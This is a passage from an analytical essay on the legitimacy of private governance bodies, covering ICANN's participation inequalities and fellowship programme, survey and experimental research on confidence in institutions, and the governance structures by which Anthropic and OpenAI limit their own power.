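Companies hold every seat on the boards of GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum. ICANN is far more open. Anyone can register for its public meetings free of charge, listen to most sessions and join many of the groups that draft its policies. But this openness does little for people who lack the means to take part.

### What it takes to be heard

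ICANN holds three public meetings a year, in different parts of the world. Its four-day meeting in Seville in June 2026 had 134 sessions, lasting 182.5 hours in total (ICANN, 2026). A company that sells domain names can pay a team to attend for the week and divide up the sessions, while a volunteer from Kampala has to find the money for the fare, get a visa and take time off work, and can attend only one session at a time.

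Meetings are only part of the work. A working group can take years to agree on a policy, mostly through conference calls and long email discussions in English. Its members need to understand how domain names work and what dozens of acronyms mean. Those who are still there when the group settles the wording usually have more influence than those who made a good speech early on, which favours people whose employers pay them to stay.

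### Who turns up

Where ICANN meets has a large effect on who is in the room. Lindqvist, ICANN's chief executive, published the regional figures for its March 2026 meeting in Mumbai, which differ sharply from those for Seville:

| Region | Mumbai, in person | Seville, in person | Seville, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Asia, Australia and the Pacific | 58% | 16% | 30% |
| Europe | 15% | 44% | 21% |
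| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| North America | 18% | 27% | 22% |

Africans made up 7% of in-person attendees at both meetings, although nearly a fifth of the world's population lives in Africa. Distance seems to explain much of this. When ICANN met in Kigali, Rwanda, in June 2024, 593 people from Africa took part in person or online, compared with 212 for the Seville meeting. These totals include ICANN's own staff, and ICANN does not break them down by sector, so it is unclear how many of these people worked for governments or domain companies.

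Distance can't explain everything, because Meta's Oversight Board had a similar imbalance even though appealing to it required no travel. In the board's first months, North Americans and Europeans submitted about two-thirds of the appeals, and people in sub-Saharan Africa submitted about 2%. Appeals were free, but users had to know that the board existed and how to submit a case.

### What insiders think about inequality

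Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, tested whether imbalances like these make people think less of ICANN. They used interviews with 467 regular participants, meaning people who had attended at least three of nine ICANN meetings between October 2015 and June 2018. The interviewees were all 30 people who served on the board in that period, 132 staff and 305 members of the wider community. About half the people approached agreed to take part.

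The interviewers asked who had more influence in ICANN along five lines, such as men or women, and how much of a problem any imbalance was. The averages were:

| Imbalance | Size (0 = none, 3 = largest) | How problematic (0 = not at all, 4 = highly) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong over weak English speakers | 2.21 | 2.13 |
| Global North over Global South | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| White people over people of colour | 1.36 | 1.61 |
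| Older over younger people | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Men over women | 1.13 | 1.48 |

People at a disadvantage usually saw the inequality as larger or were more troubled by it. For example, women saw a larger gender gap than men did, and people with weaker English were more troubled by the advantage of fluent speakers.

Jongen and Scholte measured legitimacy by asking people how much confidence they had in the way ICANN currently worked, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. They then tested whether confidence was linked to perceived inequality, controlling for factors such as a person's role in ICANN and satisfaction with its accountability.

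They found that each extra point of perceived inequality between North and South went with 37% lower odds of higher confidence in ICANN. The other four imbalances had no detectable link with confidence, even among the people they disadvantaged. Before the interviewers had raised inequality, only 20 of the 467 people mentioned any of the five when explaining their opinion of ICANN. Satisfaction with ICANN's accountability had a much stronger link with confidence, as each extra point went with about 3.5 times the odds of higher confidence.

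The analysis may understate the effect of inequality. Suppose a Kenyan engineer notices that Americans dominate a working group, concludes that ICANN doesn't answer to people like her, and loses confidence in it. Because Jongen and Scholte held satisfaction with accountability constant, they would attribute much of her loss of confidence to poor accountability rather than to inequality. Confidence is also only a rough measure of legitimacy, since someone can think ICANN works well without believing it has the right to make rules.

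Still, the people who run ICANN can apparently see an imbalance, dislike it and go on supporting the organisation. Jongen and Scholte conclude that these insiders are unlikely to insist on greater equality when it competes with other goals. ICANN would therefore risk little of its sociological legitimacy among them by leaving the imbalance in place. Their confidence in ICANN doesn't show whether the imbalance is fair, which is a question of normative legitimacy.

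### The people who never joined

The ICANN survey can't fully show whether cost keeps people away because, as Jongen and Scholte acknowledge, it left out people who could not afford to attend and people who came once or twice and gave up in frustration. Several respondents remarked that people who don't speak English don't show up, and one woman had stopped taking part after sexual intimidation.

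The sample was lopsided, with 120 people on the advantaged side of all five divisions (white men over 40 from the Global North with advanced English) and only five on the disadvantaged side of all five. Over a third of the sample worked for ICANN or sat on its board, and staff and board members both had more confidence in it than other participants did. Some people who had lost confidence in ICANN because of inequality had probably stopped taking part before the interviews.

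People affected by private rules are also largely missing from the boards that make them. MSI Integrity, a non-profit that studied multistakeholder schemes for a decade, reviewed 40 of them in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). Only about one in eight had affected people, such as farm workers or villagers, on its governing body. MSI Integrity concluded that these schemes could be useful places for companies and their critics to talk, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights.

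Defenders of the schemes can reply that unions and campaign groups sit on many of the boards and speak for people who can't spare weeks for committee work. This is a good answer for unions, whose members can vote their leaders out, but a weaker one for a London charity that speaks for villagers in Borneo, who did not choose it and can't dismiss it. A scheme can also help people who have no seat on its board, so the figure on seats is better evidence of who decides than of what the schemes achieve.

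### What became of ICANN's fellows

ICANN's main remedy is its fellowship programme. Since 2007 it has paid for people from underrepresented communities to attend its meetings, and it also gives them training and a mentor. Many more people want to come than it can fund. For the March 2024 meeting in Puerto Rico, it received 378 applications and initially picked 40 (ICANN, 2024).

In its survey of the programme's first ten years, ICANN (2017) tried to reach all 602 former fellows, and 317 replied. Of these, 62% were still involved in ICANN's community, and 18% described themselves as current or former leaders. Fellows who were no longer involved were probably less likely to reply. If none of those who didn't reply was still involved, the figures for all 602 would be 33% and 10%.

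The fellowship paid for people to travel to a meeting, but not to the next one. Among fellows who had stopped taking part, 61% said they couldn't afford to attend, and 31% didn't know how to get involved.

Of the 198 fellows who were still involved in ICANN, almost half had joined At-Large, which represents ordinary users, and another 18% had joined the non-commercial group. Only eight reported belonging to the groups for registries and registrars, the companies that sign contracts with ICANN. The programme therefore added members to users' groups but did little to change who spoke for the industry.

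Staying involved can also mean little more than being on a mailing list. Of the 198, 61 said they actively contributed to or led working groups, and 35 said the same about ICANN's public consultations.

ICANN's *Draft Summary of Findings from the Community Consultation* (2018) reports that people thought the programme was good at bringing in newcomers from neglected regions but less good at getting them to work on policy. Some saw it as a free travel scheme, and one person complained that fellows were relatively privileged friends of earlier fellows. About half of respondents couldn't judge whether the programme worked, because ICANN had not been measuring the results.

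ICANN then redesigned the programme. Its community groups now appoint mentors and selection committee members, and fellows get more preparation and must report back afterwards. The NCSG, ICANN's non-commercial group, largely endorsed the new approach, including the more open selection process.

In a follow-up survey, ICANN (2022) found that 84% of recent fellows who replied were still involved. This is hard to compare with the earlier survey's 62%, because that survey went back ten years, while some of the newer fellows had started less than a year before. The sample was also small, with 72 replies from 86 people. Eight fellows had helped to draft or lead work on a policy report, which is better evidence of influence than attendance is.

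By the fifteenth anniversary of its fellowship programme, ICANN had funded more than 800 fellows, and more than 100 of them held positions in its community. Some would have reached those positions without help, because ICANN picks applicants partly for their potential. ICANN could better estimate the programme's effect by following applicants who narrowly missed a place and comparing them with those who narrowly won one. It receives hundreds of applications for each meeting, so it has plenty of people to compare.

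### Online access, translation and reserved votes

Joining online costs much less than flying to Spain. Of the Africans who took part in the Seville meeting, 57% did so online, compared with 16% of the Europeans. Without online access, Africans would have made up a much smaller share of the participants.

But online participants miss the corridor conversations where people often settle their differences, and they still need a good connection. ICANN reimbursed some of them for internet costs until it ended the scheme in July 2023.

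Translation also helps with only part of the problem. At a session in Mumbai for African users, ICANN provided interpretation between English, French and Arabic. That lets a French speaker follow the discussion, but they may still have to argue over a policy's wording in English by email. Machine translation is making this easier, and ICANN's African users already have it on their mailing list.

Time and persistence may be harder to supply. Adebunmi Akinbo, one of the African users' representatives, told the Mumbai session that new individual members often "turn off the mic" within about two months of joining (ICANN, 2026, transcript). He proposed weekly sessions for newcomers, a guide to the acronyms, and a mentor to help each person through their first public consultation.

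An ICANN fellowship covers travel but doesn't come with a vote. In the FSC, Southern members keep half of each chamber's votes even when few of them can travel. If every Southern member of one chamber stayed away, a motion would fail for lack of a quorum, so Northern members who want to pass one have a reason to help Southern members vote.

But a well-funded timber company in Brazil also counts as Southern, while a village without a lawyer or an internet connection may have nobody in the assembly.

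### African users write to ICANN's board

AFRALO, the African branch of ICANN's At-Large community, has sent statements to ICANN since 2010. In February 2026 its chair, Hadia Elminiawi, sent the board a statement that AFRALO's members had worked out with other Africans at ICANN's Dublin meeting the previous October. According to Domain Brief's *Afrikanische Nutzervertretung fordert Geld, der Vorstand antwortet mit einer Bestandsaufnahme*, they asked for more African fellows, more places in the newcomer programmes and more training. They also asked for money for internet exchange points, where networks connect locally, and for a copy of ICANN's root server in every country that needed one.

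A month later, in Mumbai, the board member Catherine Adeya told African fellows that engagement with them was "very big for the board right now". The board formally answered on 31 August, almost seven months after the letter. Its chair, Sinha (2026), thanked AFRALO and listed what ICANN was already doing, including technical training and work on exchange points and root servers, but did not mention fellowships or newcomer places.

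On some points, Sinha reasonably replied that affordable internet access depends on governments and many others, and that ICANN's job is to coordinate names and numbers. But ICANN runs the fellowships itself, so it could have answered the fellowship request by saying how many it would fund. Her reply didn't say, so although ICANN hadn't refused, AFRALO still didn't know whether more Africans would get places.

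The exchange shows the limits of a right to be heard, because the board replied politely and at length but AFRALO had no way to make it address a particular request. Elminiawi (2026), in *ICANN86 AFRALO AfrICANN session*, had already proposed reviewing 11 earlier AFRALO statements on ICANN's transparency and accountability to see which concerns were still unresolved. That would be a better test of AFRALO's influence than counting its statements.

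ICANN has since announced its plans for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. ICANN will take part in sessions on barriers to participation and on Africa's technical community. CircleID's *ICANN Outlines Internet Governance Agenda for IGF 2026* points out that the announcement sets no measurable targets for getting more Africans involved.

### Captions, interpreters and budget cuts

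A plane ticket to Nairobi is of little use to a deaf participant without captions or a sign language interpreter. The UN's Internet Governance Forum is not a private body and makes no binding rules, but it depends on the same kind of open participation as ICANN. Hellerstein, one of two coordinators of the forum's disability coalition, has said that the number of people with disabilities who take part in internet governance discussions is "extremely small".

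Muhammad Shabbir argues in *The First Casualty* (CircleID, November 2026) that accessibility is among the first things institutions cut when money is short. His main example is the UN in Geneva, where officials moved in early 2026 to withdraw captions and International Sign interpretation from the March sessions of the Human Rights Council and of the committee that monitors disability rights. Some of that committee's members needed these services to do their work, and the committee called the decision discrimination. The UN restored the funding after public complaints, 20 days before the sessions were due to start.

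Shabbir's evidence from Geneva supports a warning about the Nairobi forum, but it doesn't prove that the forum has made similar cuts. It shows that funded inclusion can be fragile. Someone who doesn't know until three weeks beforehand whether there will be an interpreter may reasonably decide not to go. Cutting interpretation can therefore reduce attendance, and a budget officer may later cite the low turnout as a sign of low demand.

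The disability coalition also runs its own fellowship, with support from Google and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers. According to CircleID's *From Access to Agency*, applicants can list what they need, such as a personal assistant or a sign language interpreter, and can ask for help to take part in person or online. The fellowship therefore suits people whose main expense is something other than airfare.

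### Can people criticise the body that pays their fare?

Google has a large stake in how governments regulate the internet, and an advocate might hesitate to criticize Google if it pays for their interpreter. According to Hellerstein, an independent committee chooses the coalition's fellows. This makes it harder for a sponsor to reward its friends, though the sponsor can still stop giving money.

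ICANN's fellows have more reason to be careful, because they may want a second fellowship or a job from ICANN. At least two of the former fellows who answered the 2017 survey had gone on to work there. BTW Media's *Fellowship is access, not authority* recommends confidential ways for fellows to complain and a promise that criticism won't affect future funding. It also warns ICANN against treating fellows as proof that their regions agreed to its decisions, since nobody in those regions elected them.

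The objection that funded participants depend on ICANN is sound, but almost all participants depend on whoever sends them, including registries' lawyers and government delegates. If ICANN stopped paying for travel, many of the remaining participants would be people whose employers profit from its decisions.

Recent events also suggest that participants who receive ICANN funding can still challenge ICANN. The committee that speaks for users relies heavily on ICANN to cover its travel costs, yet it alone challenged the board over the delayed accountability reviews. The registries, which can pay their own costs, supported the board.

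The committee has advantages that a first-time fellow lacks. The bylaws guarantee its existence, regional user groups choose most of its members, and ICANN's staff don't decide who sits on it. A fellow applies as an individual and may have to ask for money again next year. ICANN could narrow that difference by promising fellows support for several years and letting community groups decide on renewals, so that a fellow who criticised the board would already have funding for the next meeting.

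## Do these strategies change what people believe about a body?

Private transnational bodies spend money on fellowships, committee seats and published reasons partly in the hope that more people will accept their rules. Researchers can test whether people do by measuring sociological legitimacy.

### How researchers measure belief

Surveys usually ask how much confidence a person has in an institution. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, prefer the word "confidence" because it describes a general faith that can outlast a decision the person dislikes. It also leaves open where that faith comes from, whereas asking whether an institution is fair would assume that fairness is what makes people accept it.

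Some researchers interview people who know an institution well and ask them to explain their answers. Others survey thousands of people who may barely have heard of it. Both methods can show that people who like an institution's procedures also have confidence in it, but neither can easily show which came first, because someone who already trusts ICANN may judge its procedures generously.

Experiments avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same institution, then ask everyone the same question. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers very probably comes from the descriptions.

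### Confidence in ICANN, from the board outwards

Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, combined two surveys. One covered the 467 ICANN insiders whose views on inequality they later analysed, along with 62 people who worked on internet governance but took no part in ICANN. They asked how much confidence each person had in ICANN's current workings:

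| Group | People interviewed | Average confidence (0 = very low, 4 = very high) |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN's staff | 132 | 3.11 |
| ICANN's board | 30 | 3.00 |
| ICANN's wider community | 305 | 2.45 |
| Informed outsiders | 62 | 2.18 |

In *ICANN Legitimacy*, an early presentation of the results, Jongen and Scholte (2019) reported that a third of the staff had very high confidence in ICANN, compared with a tenth of the community and only one outsider.

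The other survey covered 860 leading figures in politics, government, business, the media, research and civil society. They came from six countries and from international organisations, and had no involvement in internet policy. They gave ICANN an average of 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, which placed it fifth among fourteen global institutions. The World Health Organization came first with 2.1 and FIFA last with 0.8, while the FSC scored 1.6. But half of them gave no answer on ICANN or said they didn't know, so its score reflects only those who had an opinion.

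When Jongen and Scholte put both surveys on one scale, the leaders had slightly more confidence in ICANN than the informed outsiders did. This small gap means little, because the two surveys used differently worded answer options. Confidence is clearly lower in ICANN's community than among its staff, and lower again among the informed outsiders, but there is no sign that it is lower still among the leaders.

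People may also favour a body whose meetings they attend. ICANN's insiders rated their confidence in ICANN at 2.54 out of 4 and in the UN's Internet Governance Forum at 2.02. The informed outsiders, whom Jongen and Scholte had recruited from the Forum's regular participants, rated ICANN at 2.18 and the Forum at 2.52. Attendance can't fully explain these ratings, though, because ICANN's insiders had more confidence in the regional address registries and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, than in ICANN.

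### Does insiders' approval carry over to the public?

ICANN's insiders are a poor guide to what other people think. Insiders from sub-Saharan Africa averaged 2.72 out of 4, and those from East, South and Southeast Asia averaged 2.83, both higher than the 2.51 average among North American insiders. Someone who had interviewed only insiders might conclude from these figures that ICANN had won over the regions it once neglected.

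Leaders outside ICANN answered very differently. Among them, confidence in ICANN was lowest in the Philippines (1.27 out of 3) and South Africa (1.29), and highest in the United States (1.93).

Jongen and Scholte suggest that ICANN's spending on outreach since 2012 may explain why insiders from poorer regions think well of it. If so, the outreach raised confidence only among the people it reached. Or perhaps only enthusiasts take the trouble to join from so far away. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the same people's confidence before they first attended and again a year or two later.

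Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because they judged that too few people had heard of ICANN. Most people who live under ICANN's rules therefore neither approve nor disapprove of it. That suits ICANN while nothing goes wrong, but when something does, many people may first hear of it from its critics, as some charities probably did when the sale of .org became news.

### What confident insiders like about ICANN

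The same interviewees rated, from 1 to 5, how much various features of ICANN mattered to them and how well ICANN delivered each one. Jongen and Scholte found that technical stability scored highest on both, with 4.87 for importance and 4.35 for delivery. Interviewees rated ICANN's delivery at 3.82 for letting stakeholders take part but only 2.69 for making decisions on time. Promoting democratic values in wider society mattered much less to them, scoring 3.12 for importance.

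*Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2023) then examined which of these judgements were associated with confidence in ICANN. It divided them into purpose (what ICANN is for), procedure (how it decides) and performance (what it achieves). Many features were clearly linked to confidence, but some were not. People's personal circumstances and home societies also mattered.

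In a conference summary, Jongen and Scholte reported that people were more likely to have high confidence in ICANN if they were satisfied with several aspects of its purpose, with how fair, democratic and expert its procedures were, and with its success at solving technical problems. The summary lists no such link for democratic or fair results, such as protecting human rights or sharing costs and benefits evenly.

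This fits the finding that perceived inequalities other than the North-South gap had little connection with confidence. It is encouraging for a body that spends heavily on consultation, but these are correlations among people who chose to stay.

### What one sentence can do

Dellmuth and colleagues ran an experiment on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in 2016. Some people read a single favourable sentence about an international organisation, such as that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10.

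Each participant went through three rounds, on the UN's work on conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Averaged over the three, every kind of sentence raised confidence:

| What the sentence described | Rise in confidence, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
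| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

People therefore care about both procedure and results. The effects are modest, but the largest is about as big as the gap between the control group's confidence in the UN Security Council and in the IMF. The sentence about an equal say had the smallest effect, which is awkward for bodies that rely on giving every group a seat for their legitimacy, although a different wording might have had a larger effect.

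The effects varied widely by organisation and issue. Five of the six sentences raised confidence in the IMF, only the two about democracy and openness did so for the UN's work on conflict, and none clearly did so for its work on climate change. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of an organisation with more power over its members, as the IMF has. People may also know less about the IMF, and so change their minds more easily when they learn something new. Most people know even less about ICANN or the FSC, so their opinions of these bodies may be even easier to change. However, the experiment covered only organisations that governments had created.

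### Praise, criticism and admitting mistakes

What an institution says about itself competes with what others say about it. *Legitimacy Politics* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) reports an experiment in Germany, Britain and the United States in which people read praise or criticism of organisations such as the UN and the World Trade Organization. The researchers attributed each message to a government, an NGO or the organisation itself.

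Criticism changed people's confidence more than praise did. Praise from governments and NGOs could raise confidence in an organisation, but the organisation's praise of itself did not. When an organisation admitted mistakes, confidence in it fell sharply, probably because people believed the admission.

Buchanan and Keohane's test and ISEAL's code both call for candour, but a scheme that publishes its failures may lose public confidence that a more secretive rival keeps. The more open scheme could still gain confidence later if journalists and campaigners came to trust it and said so, but a single survey wouldn't detect that.

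Institutions also have a reason to play down their power. In their chapter on communication about authority and purpose, Dellmuth and Tallberg found that people in Germany and the United States had less confidence in organisations that appeared to have extensive authority over their member states. For this reason, ICANN's habit of describing its work as technical rather than political may have helped it, whether or not that was accurate.

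### Experts, juries and algorithms

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues tested a private company's decisions instead. They recruited 93 American Facebook users through a website for small online jobs. Each participant saw four of nine posts that people in a trial run had disagreed about. The posts involved hate speech, misinformation or incitement to violence.

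Pan and colleagues told participants whether each post had stayed up or come down, and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of Facebook users. The researchers had chosen the outcomes at random. Participants then answered five questions, including whether they were satisfied with the decision, whether the decision-maker could be fair, and whether it should have the authority to make such decisions. The researchers combined the answers into a score with a 20-point range.

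Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries, although Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best because they are more democratic. The panels also scored one point higher than contractors, but that difference was too uncertain to rely on. Many participants worried that other users would impose their own opinions.

Half of the participants chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but a third chose it as the least trustworthy, often because they thought it couldn't understand context. An AI company that lets a model enforce its rules may therefore persuade people that the model is neutral without persuading them to accept its decisions.

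Participants' scores for the decision-maker depended far more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it. Those who agreed most strongly gave scores about 7.4 points higher than those who disagreed most strongly, roughly four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Agreement alone explained about 27% of the variation in scores.

The measure probably exaggerates this effect, because one of the five questions asked about satisfaction with the decision. But Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analysed the questions separately. People who disliked one ruling were also less willing to let whoever made it keep making decisions.

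Of the participants who thought the expert panel was the most impartial, only 8% gave independence from Facebook as a reason. The short descriptions didn't explain how Facebook had chosen the panel. One participant asked "what are the experts experts in?", but most didn't raise such questions. Meta's Oversight Board might therefore have gained some approval just from its members' expertise, even if Meta had kept the power to dismiss them all.

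The study was small, and participants spent about fifteen minutes on it. People who watched a real panel for years might care more about who paid it.

### Does belief show a right to rule?

Jongen and Scholte don't draw that conclusion from their surveys, which they present as a study of what people believe about ICANN, not what people should believe. Belief still matters morally, because a rule-maker that nobody accepts can't deliver the benefits that might justify its power.

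Approval would also be good evidence of decent conduct if it came from people who knew the body well, could leave it easily and had nothing to gain from it. But such people are hard to find. ICANN's staff know it well but depend on it for their salaries, many of its regular participants have business interests in it, and the public has no such ties but knows almost nothing about ICANN.

The experiments suggest that people would often keep approving of a body even if it behaved worse, which is a reason to value their approval less. Confidence in the UN rose after people read one sentence about public meetings, which they had no chance to check. Facebook users judged contractors and juries by decisions that were made at random, and so were no evidence of how well either would judge a post.

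Suppose two companies each set up a panel to review their decisions. The first hires famous experts, controls their pay, steers them away from unpopular rulings and gets a well-known charity to praise them. The second gives its panel secure funding, lets it make unpopular rulings and publishes its mistakes. Judging by these experiments, the first company would probably do better in an opinion poll.

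It might not do better for long, because criticism is powerful and a journalist who found out about the pay could undo the effect of years of praise. But somebody has to find out first. Meta's misleading account of cross-check, for example, stood until an employee leaked documents.

Pollsters could tell a random half of respondents about the body's worst documented failures and who funds it, then compare the two halves' confidence in the body. If confidence were much lower in the better-informed half, the body's ordinary poll results would mostly reflect how little people knew about it.

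## How have AI developers limited their own power?

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have given other people legal powers over the companies. This goes further than appointing famous advisers, which could win a company public approval even if it ignored them. Such arrangements, by which a company limits its own future choices, are called self-binding devices. Their strength depends on who can use the powers and who can revoke them.

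### Companies with a purpose besides profit

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with the public good. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show why this matters. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth that turning him down would have breached their duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he would police public debate unfairly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the harm to the public.

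According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

The law frees directors more than it restricts them. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, protects directors' decisions about how to balance profit and public benefit if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision. Only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, so people harmed by a model can't sue on those grounds. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

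Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the company's legal form, a public benefit corporation, lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public. Anthropic therefore let people other than investors choose most of its board.

### Trustees who choose the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share in Anthropic. The share pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business, but it lets the trust elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. This power grew in stages. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three. It is a "purpose trust", which means its trustees run it to achieve a purpose, whereas the trustees of most trusts look after property for named people.

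The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, in consultation with the company, as Anthropic (2026) explained when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joined that January. They hold no equity in Anthropic. By late October Cuéllar was no longer among them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one empty seat:

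- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is an economist and former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security.

Anthropic's prospectus describes the trustees as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can take advice, and choosing directors calls for general judgement. But they also have to approve some of the company's reports on its models' risks, so they need to recognise when an engineer's reassurance is weak.

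They can't directly stop Anthropic from releasing a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can elect directors who would stop a release and remove directors who wouldn't, but Anthropic's directors, like ICANN's, owe their duties to the company.

The trust must also receive advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an anonymous analysis of the charter in force shortly before the listing, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to act through the directors they chose.

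The trust has not always used its full power. One of its four director seats fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to loops. For more than four months, the trust therefore had only three of six directors instead of a majority, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could break a tie.

### The founders' share

In 2026 Anthropic's founders took a new power for themselves. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. Anthropic became a public company on 19 November with five classes of share:

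| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing a majority of directors | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
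| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Class F share lets the founders elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose and decide almost everything else that goes to a shareholder vote. Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit. At that ratio, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and together they would keep their 50.1% of the votes afterwards.

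The founders' power has some limits. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

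Anthropic can make a serious case for this arrangement. Without it, a fund that bought a large stake could press the board to release a model early or cut spending on safety research. Under the arrangement, the fund can't outvote the founders or replace the directors the trust chose. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust will still be there when most of the founders have gone.

But the founders' share, which protects the company from investors, does not protect the public from the founders. Anthropic has also used a Nasdaq exemption for companies controlled by one shareholder, in this case the trust. The exemption let it put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations and governance, where listed companies normally need independent directors.

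### Who can overrule the trust?

The lawyers who designed the trust did not want it to be permanent in all circumstances, and they explained in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. This was a reasonable precaution with an untried institution, because five trustees who choose their own successors might turn out to be foolish, and nobody else could remove them.

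It was also a loophole of unknown size. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic hadn't published the trust agreement, so outsiders couldn't tell how many shareholders it took to override the trustees. If Amazon, Google and a few others could have done it, the trust would have had no real power.

Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, and anyone can now read it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That answers the worry about investors, but it means the trust can restrain Anthropic's leaders only as long as the staff don't side with them against it. Employees might well refuse to do so, since many join Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they also depend on its leaders for their jobs, and many have a lot of money in its shares.

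Few people can go to court to enforce the agreement. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the trustees, the company and the founders' company can all do so. Other shareholders need at least 10% of the relevant votes, held for a year before they sue and kept until the case ends. Reuters put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion before the listing. If only half of that were in shares that count towards the 10%, a group would still need $75 billion of them to sue.

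Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he has seen. But he also calls it "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The founders helped select the first trustees. This may have brought in people who care about the mission or people the founders found agreeable, and an outsider can't easily tell which until there is an open disagreement.

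### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no vote on the board. But it offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

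The board had clear legal power, but it failed because the employees could take the company's value with them to a competitor. The directors made this easier by explaining so little that few people outside the boardroom knew what they were defending.

An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, although some accounts describe the episode as a failed attempt to stop dangerous AI. It therefore isn't evidence of what would happen if a board blocked a dangerous model and explained why. But it does show that Anthropic's trustees would have to consider the staff as well as the charter before turning against a popular chief executive.

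### The foundation and the attorney general

OpenAI later proposed to loosen the non-profit's control. Ellen Aprill, an expert on charity law, told Stokel-Walker that under earlier plans the non-profit would mostly have handed out grants, with little say over the business. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, because it had built its business on assets that belonged to a charity.

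After OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owned 26% of the new public benefit corporation and could appoint and remove all of its directors. On paper, this gives the foundation more power than Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors.

A memorandum with California's attorney general also strengthened the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. When directors of the commercial company decide safety and security questions, they are not allowed to weigh investors' profits against the mission, whereas Anthropic's directors have to balance the two.

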